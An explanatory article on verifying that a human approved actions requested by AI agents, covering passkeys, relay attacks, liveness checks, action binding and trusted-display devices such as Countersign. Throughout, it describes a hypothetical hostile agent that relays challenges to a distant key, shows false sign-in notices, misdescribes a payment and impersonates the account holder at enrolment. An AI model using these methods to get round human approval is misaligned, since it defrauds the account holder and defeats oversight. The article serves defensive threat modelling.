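Electric car charging is also vulnerable to relays. Under the plug-and-charge standard, a car signs for its electricity when the driver connects the cable, but the signature doesn't identify the charging station. *Charge It to My Neighbor* (2025) demonstrates a relay that lets one car charge while another pays. It suggests either timing the exchange or including the station's identity in what the car signs. The second option requires no measurement, but the car must learn which station it is connected to from a source the attacker doesn't control, and cars currently have no way to verify this.

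Passkeys have a proximity check too. To sign in on a laptop with a passkey stored on a phone, a user scans a QR code on the laptop's screen. The phone then broadcasts a short Bluetooth message, and the laptop needs the contents of that message to complete the connection. The rest of the exchange can travel over the internet. The Bluetooth step stops a phisher who emails the QR code to a victim in another country, because the phisher's computer is too far away to receive the broadcast.

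However, the Bluetooth check doesn't time anything. Like the keyless cars, it relies on a signal's limited range, and equipment near the phone can extend that range. In the earlier example of the travelling account holder, the agent already has such equipment because it controls the tablet the account holder is carrying. It could display the office laptop's QR code on the tablet, pick up the phone's broadcast through the tablet's Bluetooth radio and send the contents back to the office. The attack would need no special hardware and nobody near the victim.

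### From the distance of a key to an approval

In a shop, the terminal measures the distance, and the payment companies decide which terminals to allow. If the bank used real distance bounding for the $4,800 invoice, the device next to the security key would be the account holder's laptop, which the agent may control. Hancke and Kuhn state that their protocol convinces only the verifier and proves nothing to anyone who doesn't trust the verifier. If the laptop is the verifier, an agent that controls it can report a round trip of a few nanoseconds for a key on another continent.

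The bank could time the approver's response itself, over the internet. Light in an optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal needs roughly 100 milliseconds to reach an approver 10,000 kilometres away and return. The bank can easily measure 100 milliseconds, but the approver also has to read the request, perhaps check the invoice, and reach for the key, which might take five seconds one day and 20 the next.

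Some invented but plausible figures show how well this hides the link. If one person's approval times have a standard deviation of three seconds, the average of *m* approvals has a standard error of 3/√*m* seconds. It would therefore take 3,600 approvals for a shift of 0.1 seconds to equal two standard errors. Even then, the bank would have to know the person's usual average exactly and assume that their habits hadn't changed. But it has to decide about this invoice after one approval. A relay could also make the answer arrive sooner, because a hired stranger who touches a key without reading anything will usually be quicker than a careful account holder.

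The bank could exclude the reading time by waiting for the touch and then timing a series of single-bit exchanges with the chip. This would be much more accurate, but it would measure only the distance to the chip, and still only roughly. With a round trip of 100 milliseconds, the formula allows any distance up to 15,000 kilometres, and no two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 kilometres apart. Even a reply in 20 milliseconds allows a distance of 3,000 kilometres. Network equipment adds its own delays, which the bank can't safely subtract because an attacker may have a faster route.

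The protocols limit the distance between two devices, so even a perfect measurement would not show the bank whether the account holder had read or understood what they were approving. An account holder in a hotel abroad is equally far away whether they knowingly approve the invoice or touch the key because of a false sign-in notice. If the account holder is at home, the agent doesn't need a relay. It can show the same false notice on the laptop that requested the payment, with the key plugged into it, and every distance check between the key and the laptop would succeed.

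Checking proximity is useful when the approver must be beside a particular terminal and the service trusts that terminal. A bank might let an agent prepare the first payment to a new supplier but require the account holder to confirm it with a card at a branch. A factory might let an agent restart a machine only after a supervisor presents a badge at the machine's control panel, where they can see whether anyone is standing in the way. In both cases a remote approval breaks the rules, so a long delay is a good reason to refuse. Distance bounding would prevent someone from relaying the answers of a card or badge that was elsewhere, provided that the terminal does the timing and the agent can't alter the results.

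For most payments the bank has no such expectation, since customers can legitimately approve them from a phone abroad. Even at the factory, where the rule makes sense, the measurement shows only that the supervisor's badge was at the panel, and a colleague could have carried it there.

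## What a touch or liveness check on a hardware-bound key proves

A colleague can use the supervisor's badge because the badge doesn't check who is holding it. But a device that stores a passkey can refuse to sign until someone touches it, enters a PIN or presents a fingerprint, and the data it signs records what it checked. A recent design goes further and signs only after a phone's motion sensors have detected a living person.

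### The fields of a passkey signature

When the account holder touches the security key to approve the $4,800 payment, the browser and the key each supply part of the data that the key signs. The browser supplies the *client data*, a short text containing the bank's challenge, the type of request and the *origin* (the address of the website that made the request). The key adds the *authenticator data*, which is normally 37 bytes long. Of these, 32 bytes identify the website's domain, one holds yes-or-no flags and four hold a counter.

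If *C* is the client data, *A* the authenticator data and *k* the private key, the signature is

*s* = Sign(*k*, *A* ‖ SHA-256(*C*)).

SHA-256 is a *hash function*, which reduces a text of any length to a 32-byte value, its *hash*. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. The browser sends only the hash of the client data to the key, so the key signs the client data without being able to read it. The bank receives both parts in full and checks them field by field.

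The challenge must match the one the bank issued. A match shows that the answer is fresh, but not where it came from. W3C's sample code allows five minutes for a reply, which is plenty of time for a relay. The type field distinguishes a sign-in from an enrolment, so an attacker can't pass off one as the other. Neither field includes the payment details unless the bank builds them into the challenge.

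The origin lets the bank reject a signature made for another website. However, the browser supplies the origin, and an agent that controls the laptop can make the browser report any address. The key also uses each passkey only for the domain it was created for, but it relies on the browser to identify the current domain. An agent that works through a browser extension on the bank's own page doesn't have to falsify anything, because the origin is correct. W3C warns that malicious code running on a website's own pages could undo all the security the standard provides.

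The *user-presence* flag means the device detected a touch or a similar action. The bank must reject a sign-in signature without this flag. The presence check can't identify the person, so the flag is the same whether the account holder or a colleague touched the key.

The *user-verification* flag means that the device checked a PIN or biometric before signing. The bank has to require this check explicitly, because by default a request can succeed without it. Even then, the flag doesn't identify a person. Two verified signatures from one passkey indicate the same user, but W3C notes in its standard that several people may know the PIN or have registered their fingerprints on the same device. The first verified signature is weaker evidence, because the bank has no earlier one to compare it with. W3C tells services not to count it as a separate proof of identity and recommends another, equally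 strong check before they start relying on the flag.

PINs have another weakness on a key without its own keypad. The account holder types the PIN on the laptop, so an agent that controls the laptop can record it and reuse it for a later request. The agent then needs only a touch, which anyone could provide.

Two more flags show whether a passkey can sync to other devices and whether it is currently backed up. A bank that wants the private key to stay in one chip can refuse passkeys that can sync.

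The counter normally increases with every signature. If the bank receives a value no higher than the last one, somebody may be using a copy of the key. W3C calls this a signal, not proof, because the device may be faulty or two answers may have arrived in the wrong order. Some devices leave the counter at zero. The counter can't reveal a relay, because a forwarded request raises it just as a direct one does.

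The bank can trust the flags and the counter only as far as it trusts the device. Attestation can show that they came from a dedicated security key made by a known manufacturer. If the passkey software is part of the laptop's system, its flags may deserve no more trust than the browser's data.

Every conclusion here that relies on a signature assumes that nobody can forge one without the private key. The 2026 edition of W3C's standard gives detailed rules for elliptic-curve algorithms, and its examples also accept RSA. For both types, a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key. The standard identifies algorithms by their numbers in a public registry, so it can accommodate signatures designed to resist quantum computers, but a bank can use them only with security keys that support them.

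The fields in a sign-in response don't show that the account holder read and understood the prompt, which W3C includes in its definition of consent. A plain security key has no screen, and none of the fields records what the laptop was displaying when the account holder touched the key. W3C nonetheless describes a sign-in signature as representing consent to a specific transaction, such as a purchase.

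### Forwarding with the correct origin

Origin checking defeats a look-alike bank website because the attacker can reach the key only through the victim's browser, which won't request the bank's passkey for a page on an unrelated domain.

If the key holder is answering for someone else, the attacker doesn't need the holder's browser. The exchange could run as follows.

1. Someone at a distant computer opens a session with the bank and receives a challenge.
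2. A program on that computer writes client data containing the challenge and the bank's correct address, and calculates the hash.
3. The program sends the hash and the bank's domain over the internet to the key holder's computer, which passes them to the key through the USB port.
4. The key holder touches the key, and the signature travels back the same way.

The key receives the same kind of message as in an ordinary sign-in. Nothing in the message identifies the computer that wrote the client data, so the key can't detect that the request came from elsewhere. The bank's checks succeed, as they did when the agent relayed a challenge to the travelling account holder.

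W3C's standard generally assumes that a portable key is near the computer and communicates with it directly. If a third party carries the messages, that party controls who can reach the key, and a failure could give a malicious user signatures for other people's accounts. Under the standard, designers should consider this risk when they allow remote connections. The standard doesn't give the bank a signed field that would reveal the third party.

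### Tokens tied to a key

ThermoCAPTCHA binds sessions by comparing network addresses and browser details, which a thief who has copied a token can imitate. Three internet protocols instead require a token's holder to keep proving possession of a private key.

Token Binding, published in 2018 as RFC 8471, did this for each encrypted connection. The browser created a key pair for each website and signed a value derived from the connection. The website recorded the public key with the token and accepted the token only over connections with a signature from the matching private key. The first two editions of W3C's passkey standard included a field for Token Binding. In the 2026 edition, the field isn't expected to be used, and its name is reserved only to prevent its reuse for another purpose.

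With DPoP, published in 2023 as RFC 9449, a program sends a short signed statement alongside the token in each request. The statement contains the type of request, the web address, the time and a hash of the token. A thief who steals only the token can't produce these statements. The signature doesn't cover the body of the request, which is usually where a payment's amount and payee would be.

Google announced Device Bound Session Credentials in 2024 and was testing them in Chrome by 2025. They are meant to protect ordinary website cookies. When a user signs in, the browser creates a key pair, using the computer's secure hardware where possible. The website issues cookies that soon expire, and the browser has to sign a new challenge with that key to renew them. A stolen cookie still works on another machine, but only until it expires.

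All three protocols make a stolen token much less useful elsewhere. They don't stop an agent on the account holder's laptop, because it can send a request from there and have the key sign whatever the protocol requires, without stealing the token.

To prevent this, the signing system would have to identify the program requesting a signature. Ganesan points out that hardware can stop a program from copying a key, but most desktop operating systems can't reliably prove which program made a request. Ganesan's design therefore puts the keys behind a separate program that rejects requests from any process it didn't launch. This check runs in software, so an attacker with administrator rights can defeat it.

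### A genuine chip in the wrong computer

The bank could ask for evidence that the laptop is running only approved software. Many laptops contain a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a security chip that can record which programs the computer loads as it starts. Each program calculates the hash of the next one before running it and sends the hash to the chip. The chip combines the new hash *m* with its current record *r*:

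*r* ← H(*r* ‖ *m*).

Here H is a hash function. Software can add to the record but can't set it to a value of its choice, so malware that loads later can't erase the evidence. To check the laptop, the bank sends a nonce, which the chip signs together with *r*. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the signature came from a genuine TPM.

In 2008 the security researcher Bryan Parno described what he called the *cuckoo attack*, in which malware uses a second computer to defeat such a check. The malware on the laptop forwards the nonce to the attacker's computer, which has a genuine TPM and runs only approved software. That computer's chip signs an accurate report, and the laptop sends the report back as its own. Parno was concerned about people checking their own computers, but a bank could be deceived in the same way.

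The bank can prevent the attack if it already knows which chip is inside the laptop. A company could record the chip's public key before giving the laptop to an employee, or a manufacturer could print a hash of the key on the case. A bank that first encounters a customer's laptop over the internet has no such record.

Even a report from the right chip would only list the software that the laptop loaded, which may include an approved AI agent. If instructions hidden in an invoice later made the agent act against its user's interests, the report would not show it, because the list would stay the same.

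### Cloudflare's security-key experiment

In 2021 the internet company Cloudflare tried letting visitors click a button and touch a security key instead of solving a CAPTCHA, which is meant to let any human through. Meunier, in *Humanity wastes about 500 years per day on CAPTCHAs*, assumed that 4.6 billion internet users each see a CAPTCHA every ten days and spend 32 seconds on it, which comes to roughly 500 years of human time a day.

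Cloudflare used only the enrolment part of the passkey standard. The visitor's security key created a new key pair and produced an attestation for it. Cloudflare checked that the attestation came from a trusted manufacturer and then discarded the new public key, so visitors didn't need an account. The experiment started with three brands of security key, and Cloudflare later added biometric systems such as Apple's Face ID. To protect visitors' privacy, the company relied on manufacturers giving the same attestation key to at least 100,000 devices, so that it could identify a device's batch but not the individual device.

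*Let The Right One In* (Whalen, Meunier and colleagues, 2022) analysed 1,896 sessions in which people tried a public demonstration with their own devices. About half the attempts succeeded. Completing the task took 10.6 seconds, roughly half as long as a picture CAPTCHA. Of the 93 people who answered a survey, 75% said they were likely to use the new method where possible. These results show that many people who chose to try the method found it convenient, but they don't measure how well it kept bots out.

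The challenge contained the time and details of the visitor's browser, including its network address, so that a program couldn't use the answer in another browser. As with ThermoCAPTCHA, forwarding is still possible, because a customer's browser could send its own challenge to a distant security key and get the answer back.

An attacker might also use a machine to press the touch sensor, as Whalen and colleagues acknowledge, although they consider biometric sensors resistant to this. Meunier gives the example of a drinking bird, a toy that rocks back and forth and could tap a key with its beak. He argues that the key's attestation speed would make the bird slower than professional CAPTCHA-solving services, and that Cloudflare's other defences against bots would remain.

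Someone later tested the idea and published an account of building a "WebAuthn click farm". In *Cryptographic Attestation of Personhood*, its help page about the experiment, Cloudflare praises the test but denies that it broke the system, arguing that the test showed an attack would cost more than under the existing CAPTCHA model.

The argument about speed compares one key with an entire business, but an attacker can buy more keys. Suppose a key could produce an attestation every five seconds, the time Meunier gives for a visitor to complete the whole process. One key would produce 17,280 a day, and 58 keys could match the million CAPTCHAs a day that Motoyama and colleagues estimated for the whole solving industry in 2010. At $1 to $4 per 1,000, one key's daily output would sell for about $17 to $69, so the key might pay for itself within days.

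Cloudflare's privacy protection would make such a farm harder to find, because at least 100,000 keys looked the same and the company couldn't count how often any one of them had been used. It could block the whole batch, but that would shut out the honest owners too. It would therefore have to rely largely on its other checks, such as those on network addresses and browser behaviour.

By 2022 Cloudflare was working on other replacements for CAPTCHAs. *A History of Human Interaction Proofs* (ramimac.me, 2023) describes Private Access Tokens, with which Apple vouches for the visitor, and Turnstile, which combines those tokens with behavioural checks.

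A bank has an advantage over Cloudflare because it recognises the account holder's own key, but an attacker needs only one touch of that key to redirect the $4,800. If the account holder left the key plugged in beside a motor that the agent could use to touch it, the user-presence flag would no longer be evidence that a human was present.

### Signing after a liveness check

*A-Tag* (Gharib, Burns and Zizi, 2026) presents a phone app that tests for a living person before every signature. All three authors work for Aerendir Mobile, the company behind the system. The test relies on tiny, irregular hand movements that a phone's motion sensors can record. A human hand is never completely still, because the nervous system's control of the muscles produces these movements.

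To sign a file *f*, A-Tag works as follows.

1. The app calculates the file's hash, *h* = H(*f*).
2. A part of the app called the authenticator runs the liveness check, which records one second of movement and decides whether a person is present.
3. If the check succeeds, the phone's security chip signs *h* together with a counter and a value that identifies this installation of the app.
4. The app combines the signature and the signed data into a tag for the file.

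The process took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on the two phones that Gharib and colleagues tested. Anyone with the file can check with A-Tag's server that the public key is still valid, then recalculate the file's hash and verify the signature. Each signature requires a new liveness check, so a program can't sign a series of files unattended after the user unlocks the phone once.

Gharib and colleagues cite an earlier paper on the detection method, which found a false acceptance rate of 0.00015 in 61,000 attempts on Android phones, or about nine false acceptances, and none in 40,000 attempts on iPhones. Their own experiments measured speed and whether A-Tag could still recognise images after changes such as compression and cropping. With no false acceptances in 40,000 independent attempts, the true rate on iPhones could still be as high as about 3/40,000, or 0.000075, at 95% confidence.

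An attacker can also try repeatedly. The version of A-Tag in the paper allows ten requests a minute, or 14,400 a day. If each attempt without a human had a 0.00015 chance of success, an attacker could expect about two false acceptances a day and would wait 11 hours on average for the first. That may be soon enough for an attacker who needs only one payment approved. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and resemble those in the earlier tests, and a machine built to imitate a trembling hand might succeed more often.

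A-Tag's security also depends on software. Gharib and colleagues assume that an attacker can't alter or bypass the authenticator or the liveness check, and can't inject fake motion-sensor readings. The security chip protects the private key, but the authenticator runs the liveness check and then asks the chip to sign. An agent that took control of the authenticator could skip the check.

The paper's proof that tags are unforgeable doesn't remove this dependence. It shows that nobody can create a valid new tag without the chip, provided the signature algorithm is secure and the chip enforces its rules. Gharib and colleagues state that the liveness check is not part of this cryptographic guarantee, and the proof would still hold if the check accepted everything. A-Tag therefore offers more protection on a separate phone that the agent can't control than on the device where the agent runs.

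Even a perfect liveness check could accept a request that the account holder never noticed. The sensors detect small movements whenever someone holds the phone, even to read the news. In the paper's threat model, an attacker may submit any file and receives a tag if the check succeeds at that moment. So an agent that could send requests to the app might wait until the account holder picked up the phone. A security key at least requires a separate touch, even if the account holder is mistaken about the touch's purpose.

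Gharib and colleagues say that A-Tag does not try to establish who operated the phone, whether that person read or understood the file, whether a human created the file, or when it was signed. They still describe a tag as evidence that a live human authorised the signing. Given these exclusions, a tag supports only the weaker claim that a living person was probably holding the phone.

The missing time would leave a bank open to replay if it accepted a tagged invoice as an approval. The chip increases a counter with each signature, but the verification procedure doesn't check it, and the tag contains no nonce from the bank. To prevent replay, the bank would have to insert its own nonce into the file before it was signed or keep a record of the tags it had already accepted.

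### The agent's key and the account holder's key

A hardware-bound key can also sign without any human action, which is useful for an agent's routine requests. Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator* gives an agent its own key for each service, so the service can distinguish the agent's requests from the user's. The user keeps an ordinary passkey for approvals. The agent's keys stay in the laptop's secure hardware, and a background program uses them to sign requests without asking for a touch.

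Ganesan replaces the user-presence and user-verification flags with two new ones. The flag *mb* means that the request falls within limits the human set earlier, and *ha* means that a human approved this particular action. A signature with only *mb* may be enough when the agent asks for something like the bank balance. That signature shows that the agent's registered key signed the request, but not that anyone was at the laptop.

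For the $4,800 payment, the bank could also require *ha*. The message must then include a second signature, which the account holder's passkey makes over a hash of the request. The bank has to verify this signature with the account holder's public key, because the background program sets the *ha* flag, and an attacker who had taken over that program could set it without asking anyone.

The design also grades how well the agent's key is protected, from level 0 for a key stored in software to level 3 for a key in secure hardware that also isolates the agent's code. An ordinary laptop with a TPM would typically reach level 2, which protects the key but doesn't isolate the software around it. The bank can use these grades to judge how hard it would be to steal or misuse the agent's key. Even level 3 doesn't show that a human approved an action, because the agent can use the key without a human.

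The bank has to record at enrolment which key belongs to the agent and which to the account holder. If the agent substituted its own key for the account holder's then, every later approval could carry two valid signatures, both made by the agent. Ganesan has not yet built a full version of the design, so there are no measurements of how reliably people would keep the two keys apart or how carefully they would read approval requests.

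## Binding an approval to the action the human saw

In the basic exchange with the bank, the account holder's key signs a random nonce, and only the bank's own records connect that nonce to the $4,800 payment. *Action binding* makes the signature cover the payment itself, so that an approval is valid only for the exact action it describes. This works well against an agent that changes a payment after the account holder has approved it, but much less well against one that misdescribes the payment beforehand, because a plain security key has no screen where the account holder could check the payment details.

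### A challenge calculated from the payment

A passkey signs whatever challenge the service sends, so the service can calculate the challenge from the action. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, build a gateway that does this for AI agents. In simplified form, the challenge is

*c* = H(*a* ‖ *n* ‖ *e* ‖ *i*).

Here *a* is a complete description of the action, *n* is a nonce, *e* is the approval's expiry time and *i* is a number that identifies this approval request. H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The browser puts *c* into the client data, and the key signs as it would for any other challenge.

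In this example, the description *a* contains the company's account, the supplier's account ending in 2210, the amount of $4,800.00 and the invoice number. When the signature arrives, the bank recalculates *c* from the payment it is about to make and checks that it matches the challenge that the key signed. The bank also verifies the signature and checks that the time *e* has not passed and that it has not already accepted approval *i*.

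If the agent obtains an honest approval and then changes the account to one ending in 9047, or the amount from $4,800 to $48,000, the bank calculates a different challenge and refuses the payment. Submitting the approved payment twice fails because the bank has already accepted *i*, and saving the approval for next month fails because of *e*. To get around the binding, the agent would need to find two payments with the same hash.

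A careful bank could get most of this protection from a plain nonce by looking up the payment that belongs to it, but the protection would then depend entirely on the bank's software keeping the two together. Breckenridge and colleagues mention a failure called *loopjacking*, in which software applies a genuine approval of one operation to a different operation. With action binding, the signature check fails if this happens. In a dispute, action binding also lets an auditor with the account holder's public key check which payment the key signed. A signed nonce proves nothing about a payment unless the auditor trusts the bank's records.

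The description has to be unambiguous. If a bank joined the account number to the amount, a payment of 4800 to account 1234 and a payment of 800 to account 12344 would both become 12344800, and the same signature would be valid for both. Kodathala and colleagues avoid this by converting each request to a standard format with named fields in a fixed order.

The approval also has to cover the whole action. If it covers an email's recipient and text but not its blind-copy field, the agent can add a hidden recipient. An approval that identifies only the program or the session lets the agent change everything else.

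*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet's standards body, proposes a common format for similar signatures. A named approver signs the action's hash, a one-time nonce, a validity period and a reference to the relevant policy, which produces a receipt that anyone can later verify offline.

### Dynamic linking in European payment law

European payment law already contains a version of action binding, called *dynamic linking*, in Article 5 of EU Regulation 2018/389. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the rules tie the authentication code for a remote payment to the amount and the payee, require that the payer see both while authenticating, and make the code invalid if either changes. A code for paying the supplier $4,800 would therefore not work for paying the supplier $4,801 or for paying someone else $4,800.

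This is stricter than session binding, because the code approves one amount to one payee and not whatever the agent requested in the session.

The European rule is a good model for agents, but it is too narrow. Amount and payee describe most of a simple payment, but they don't distinguish a single transfer of $4,800 from an instruction to send $4,800 every month. A request to delete a folder has no amount. Kodathala and colleagues therefore extend the principle to everything the action will do.

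The rule also has two parts that need different technology. A bank can use a hash function to link a code to a payment, but making sure the payer sees the right amount and payee requires a screen that the attacker doesn't control.

### What you see is what you sign

An agent can defeat action binding by requesting the wrong payment from the start. It asks the bank to send $4,800 to the account ending in 9047, and the bank calculates the challenge for that payment. The agent then shows the supplier's invoice, with the correct account number, on the laptop's screen and asks the account holder to touch the key. The key signs the hash it receives but has no screen to show the account holder what the hash stands for.

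Every check succeeds, including the comparison of the signed challenge with the payment. The binding works as intended, since the bank makes exactly the payment that the key signed, but the account holder agreed to a different one. The binding also fails to protect the travelling account holder who touches the key after a false sign-in notice, because the key will sign a hash of the redirected payment just as it would sign a random number.

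Security researchers call the missing property *what you see is what you sign*, meaning that the signer sees exactly what the signature will cover. Breckenridge and colleagues trace the problem to research on untrusted terminals in the 1990s. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues studied it for smart cards in 1993. In 1999 Balfanz and Felten argued that a hand-held computer could be a better smart card. A hand-held computer has its own screen, whereas a smart card depends on the terminal to show its owner what it is signing.

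Banks later faced the same difficulty with malware on customers' computers. In 2008 Weigold and colleagues presented the Zurich Trusted Information Channel, a small device with a display that let customers check a transaction without relying on the computer's screen. The computer carried messages between the device and the bank but could not change what the device displayed.

Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer generalised the question in 2015 by working out which combinations of people, devices and communication channels allow a person and a server to communicate securely when the person's computer is compromised. Breckenridge and colleagues apply this framework to agent approvals, with two changes. They distinguish between channels that an attacker can read and channels on which an attacker can forge messages, whereas the original framework treated a device's channels as either fully secure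 or insecure. They also start without any shared keys, which the original allowed between the device and the server, so their analysis must cover an agent that interferes with enrolment.

### Approvals that pass only through the laptop

Breckenridge and colleagues describe an approval procedure that starts with enrolment, after which the service holds a verification key *vk*. Each later approval of a message *m*, such as a payment, should give the service a proof *π*. The service accepts if Verify(*vk*, *m*, *π*) = 1. A satisfactory procedure has two properties.

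- *Completeness*: if nobody interferes and the human agrees to *m*, the service accepts.
- *Approval-binding*: if an attacker can produce any *m* and *π* that the service accepts, then the human received a request for *m* and approved it.

Completeness rules out a procedure that rejects every request. Approval-binding must hold even though the attacker controls the laptop from enrolment onwards, starts any number of approval sessions and mixes their messages. It must also hold whichever requests the human agrees to.

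Theorem 4 states that no procedure has both properties if all communication between the human and the service passes through the agent's platform and the parties start without shared secrets. The proof shows how the agent could replace the account holder with an imitation.

1. The agent writes a program that follows the account holder's part of the procedure and answers requests as a person who agrees would.
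2. During enrolment, it sends everything meant for the account holder to this program and passes the program's answers to the bank.
3. It requests the payment to the account ending in 9047 and has the program agree.
4. The bank now receives exactly the messages that it would have received from an honest account holder who agreed to this payment. By completeness, it has to accept them.

The real account holder never saw a request, so the procedure isn't approval-binding. Adding a step, such as asking the account holder to retype the amount, choose a passphrase or answer a security question, doesn't help, because the bank has to accept the right response and the imitation can supply it. The theorem would still hold if people could do cryptography in their heads.

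A password that the account holder chose at a branch is a shared secret, so the theorem does not cover it. In practice, it protects only until the account holder types it on the laptop. The agent can then use it to approve any payment, because the password is not tied to a particular one.

The proof also assumes that software can compute any answer a human would give. CAPTCHAs were an attempt to find questions that software couldn't answer, but AI solvers now pass them, so the theorem still applies to a bank that uses one.

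The theorem covers both an approval button in the agent's own window and a "yes" in its chat. Better software on the laptop can make an attack harder, but if the agent controls the laptop completely, the bank needs evidence from outside it.

### Two conditions on a trusted device

A separate device that the agent does not control can provide this evidence, but only if it has suitable connections to both the account holder and the bank. Theorem 7 gives the exact requirements. A complete and approval-binding procedure exists if and only if both of these conditions hold:

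- The device can show the human something that the agent cannot read, or the human can send the device something that the agent cannot forge.
- The service can send the device something that the agent cannot read, or the device can send the service something that the agent cannot forge.

Breckenridge and colleagues prove the conditions necessary by extending the imitation. Without the first condition, the agent can intercept the device's request and send back the answer a human would give when agreeing. Without the second, the agent can imitate the device too, and the bank enrols a key that belongs to the imitation.

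They prove that the conditions are sufficient by constructing procedures that work. For enrolment, the device can generate a key pair and send the bank the public key with an attestation the agent can't forge. Or the bank can send the device a secret key by a route the agent can't read. The device then uses it to sign its new public key, so the bank knows the answer came from the right device.

To approve a payment, the account holder can enter it on the device, which then signs it. Alternatively, a device with a private screen can show the payment with a fresh random code, and the account holder types both into the laptop. The device signs only when it receives the code it issued for that payment. The agent can relay the code but can't learn it before the account holder types it. If the agent displays a false request with an invented code, the device won't sign because it never issued that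 code.

A single button needs more support than a keypad. A press shows that the account holder agrees, but not what they think they are agreeing to. If the agent can show them a false request, it can use a press meant for one payment to approve another. A button is therefore sufficient only with a *trusted display*, a screen on which the agent cannot show a false request. The device signs what that screen shows, so the press approves the payment the account holder saw.

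The theorems assume perfect cryptography and leave replay protection to the service, which can include a nonce in *m*, as in the formula for *c*. They also assume one human and one device, so the bank still has to establish at enrolment whose device it is. A hostile agent can still block or reorder approvals. If the account holder approved a transfer from savings and then the supplier's payment, the agent could deliver only the second approval and leave the company's account overdrawn.

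A trusted display can't show whether an invoice is genuine. If the agent has put the account number ending in 9047 on both the invoice and the payment request, the device will correctly display 9047, and the account holder will see that it matches the invoice. To notice the fraud, they would have to compare the number with something the agent couldn't alter, such as a paper contract.

### Which devices meet the conditions

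Many devices that people already use to sign in seem suitable for approvals. Breckenridge and colleagues tested several against Theorem 7, counting a protection only if the service could verify that it existed. They also considered an approver who tries to hand their approvals over to the agent. The table gives their results.

| Approver's device | Where the approver sees the action | How the approver confirms | Meets both conditions? |
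|---|---|---|---|
| Security key without a screen | On the laptop | Touch | No |
| Code by text or email | In a message that others can imitate | Typing the code on the laptop | No |
| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | Not in the app | Typing the code on the laptop | No |
| Push-approval app | In the app | Biometric | No |
| Bank card reader in signing mode | On the reader, after typing it in | PIN and payment details | Only with an honest approver |
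| Wultra Talisman | On the device | PIN on the device | Yes |
| Ledger wallet with a purpose-built app | On the device | Buttons or touchscreen | Yes |
| Countersign phone app | In the app | Biometric | Yes |

A *FIDO2 security key*, the kind of passkey device the account holder has been using, meets the condition on the service's side because its signing key is hardware-bound and attested. It fails on the human side because the laptop chooses what the key signs, even though the touch is genuine. Existing security proofs for FIDO2 don't cover this case. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that the proofs exclude compromised computers and represent the user's approval as a one-bit gesture.

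The failure comes from the missing screen, not from the passkey standard. The Wultra Talisman is also a FIDO2 device, but it has a display and a keypad. The bank encodes the action in its request, and the device shows it and waits for a PIN before signing. A device has to receive a description of the action to show it, because it can't work out a payee and an amount from a hash.

*One-time codes* fail on both sides. An authenticator app calculates its codes from a secret that the service usually shows as a QR code on the laptop's screen. An agent that reads the QR code during enrolment can calculate every later code. A texted code isn't backed by a key, its sender is easy to imitate, and an agent with access to the account holder's messages can read it. A text that names the payee and amount can still protect an attentive person whose phone the agent can't reach. But the bank can't verify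 that the phone is out of reach, so this method fails the test.

The *push-approval apps* that many companies use for signing in come closer. Breckenridge and colleagues analysed Duo Mobile in its most secure configuration, with biometric confirmation and no fallback to texted codes. Because the app is closed-source, they assumed in its favour that it signs what it displays. It still fails because enrolment relies on an activation code shown on the laptop. An agent that reads this code can enrol its own key and later approve its own requests. A bank could get adequate protection on Android, but only by trusting Duo to check the phone, display the payment and report the answer honestly.

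World's app lets people prove they are human after an iris scan. A service can use the app to ask for approval of an action, but the signed proof does not include the description shown on the screen. By default, the user confirms by tapping the screen, which software can imitate.

A *card reader* for online banking passes the test as long as the approver is honest. The account holder inserts a bank card, types the PIN and the payment details into the reader, and copies the resulting code to the laptop. The card calculates the code from the details and a secret it shares with the bank. Attestation is unnecessary because the bank wrote the secret into the card and delivered the card without involving the laptop. The reader can't check where the account holder found the payment details, so someone who copies the account number from a doctored invoice on the laptop will approve the wrong payment.

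*Hardware wallets*, which hold cryptocurrency keys, have their own screens and buttons. In the Ledger models, a secure chip controls the touchscreen or checks the software of the component that does. The chip also holds a key certified by the manufacturer. The installed app determines what the wallet displays and signs, and Breckenridge and colleagues found that none of the apps Ledger ships does what an approval requires, so they had to write their own. Wallets without attestation fail because the service can't distinguish their keys from one the agent generated.

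### Countersign and Android Protected Confirmation

Breckenridge and colleagues' app, Countersign, runs on Android phones, iPhones and Ledger wallets. On Android, the approver enrols and approves as follows.

1. At enrolment, the phone's secure hardware generates a signing key. A certificate from Google tells the service that the key cannot leave the hardware, that each use requires a biometric and that the Countersign app created it.
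2. The service also obtains a signed statement from Google that the app is genuine and that the phone runs an unmodified, recently updated version of Android.
3. For each approval, the app displays the exact message. It stops other apps from drawing over its window and checks that nothing is covering it.
4. The approver presents a fingerprint or face, and the hardware signs the text that the app displayed.
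5. The service verifies the signature along with a new statement from Google about the phone and the app.

For the redirected invoice, the phone would show the account ending in 9047 even if the laptop showed 2210. Other software on the phone might be able to read the approval screen, but that isn't enough to approve a payment, because the biometric sensor communicates directly with the secure hardware.

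Countersign is small, with about 1,000 lines of code for the service and about 150 for each app. Breckenridge and colleagues ran complete approvals on a Pixel 7, an iPhone 16 Pro Max and a Ledger Flex, which shows that it works on existing hardware. They didn't study how people would use it, and they state that an approval is not evidence that the person paid due attention.

Its main weakness on a phone is the connection between the screen and the fingerprint. The secure hardware can confirm that the biometric matched but not what the screen was showing, so the service has to rely on the app and Android for that. Google's statement reflects checks the phone made when it last started, so an attacker who took control of Android afterwards could display a false request until the next restart. On an iPhone, the service gets no evidence that the operating system is intact, and the app has to enforce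 the biometric requirement. The Ledger version avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on a phone's operating system, but the approver has to buy a separate device.

Android once had a feature called *Android Protected Confirmation*, in which an isolated part of the phone's processor drew the approval prompt and signed the message together with a hash of what it had displayed. Neither an app nor a compromised Android system could show one payment and have the hardware sign another. Google deprecated the feature because few developers used it and it was expensive to maintain. Breckenridge and colleagues ask phone makers to provide something like it again. Agent approvals might create the demand that the original lacked, since a phone with this feature would offer much of a hardware wallet's protection without a second device.

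### Approval products for AI agents

Companies already sell or demonstrate approval systems for agents, and their announcements tend to emphasise the user's touch or face scan. To judge such a system by Theorem 7, a bank would also need to know whether the signature covers the action and which device displays the request.

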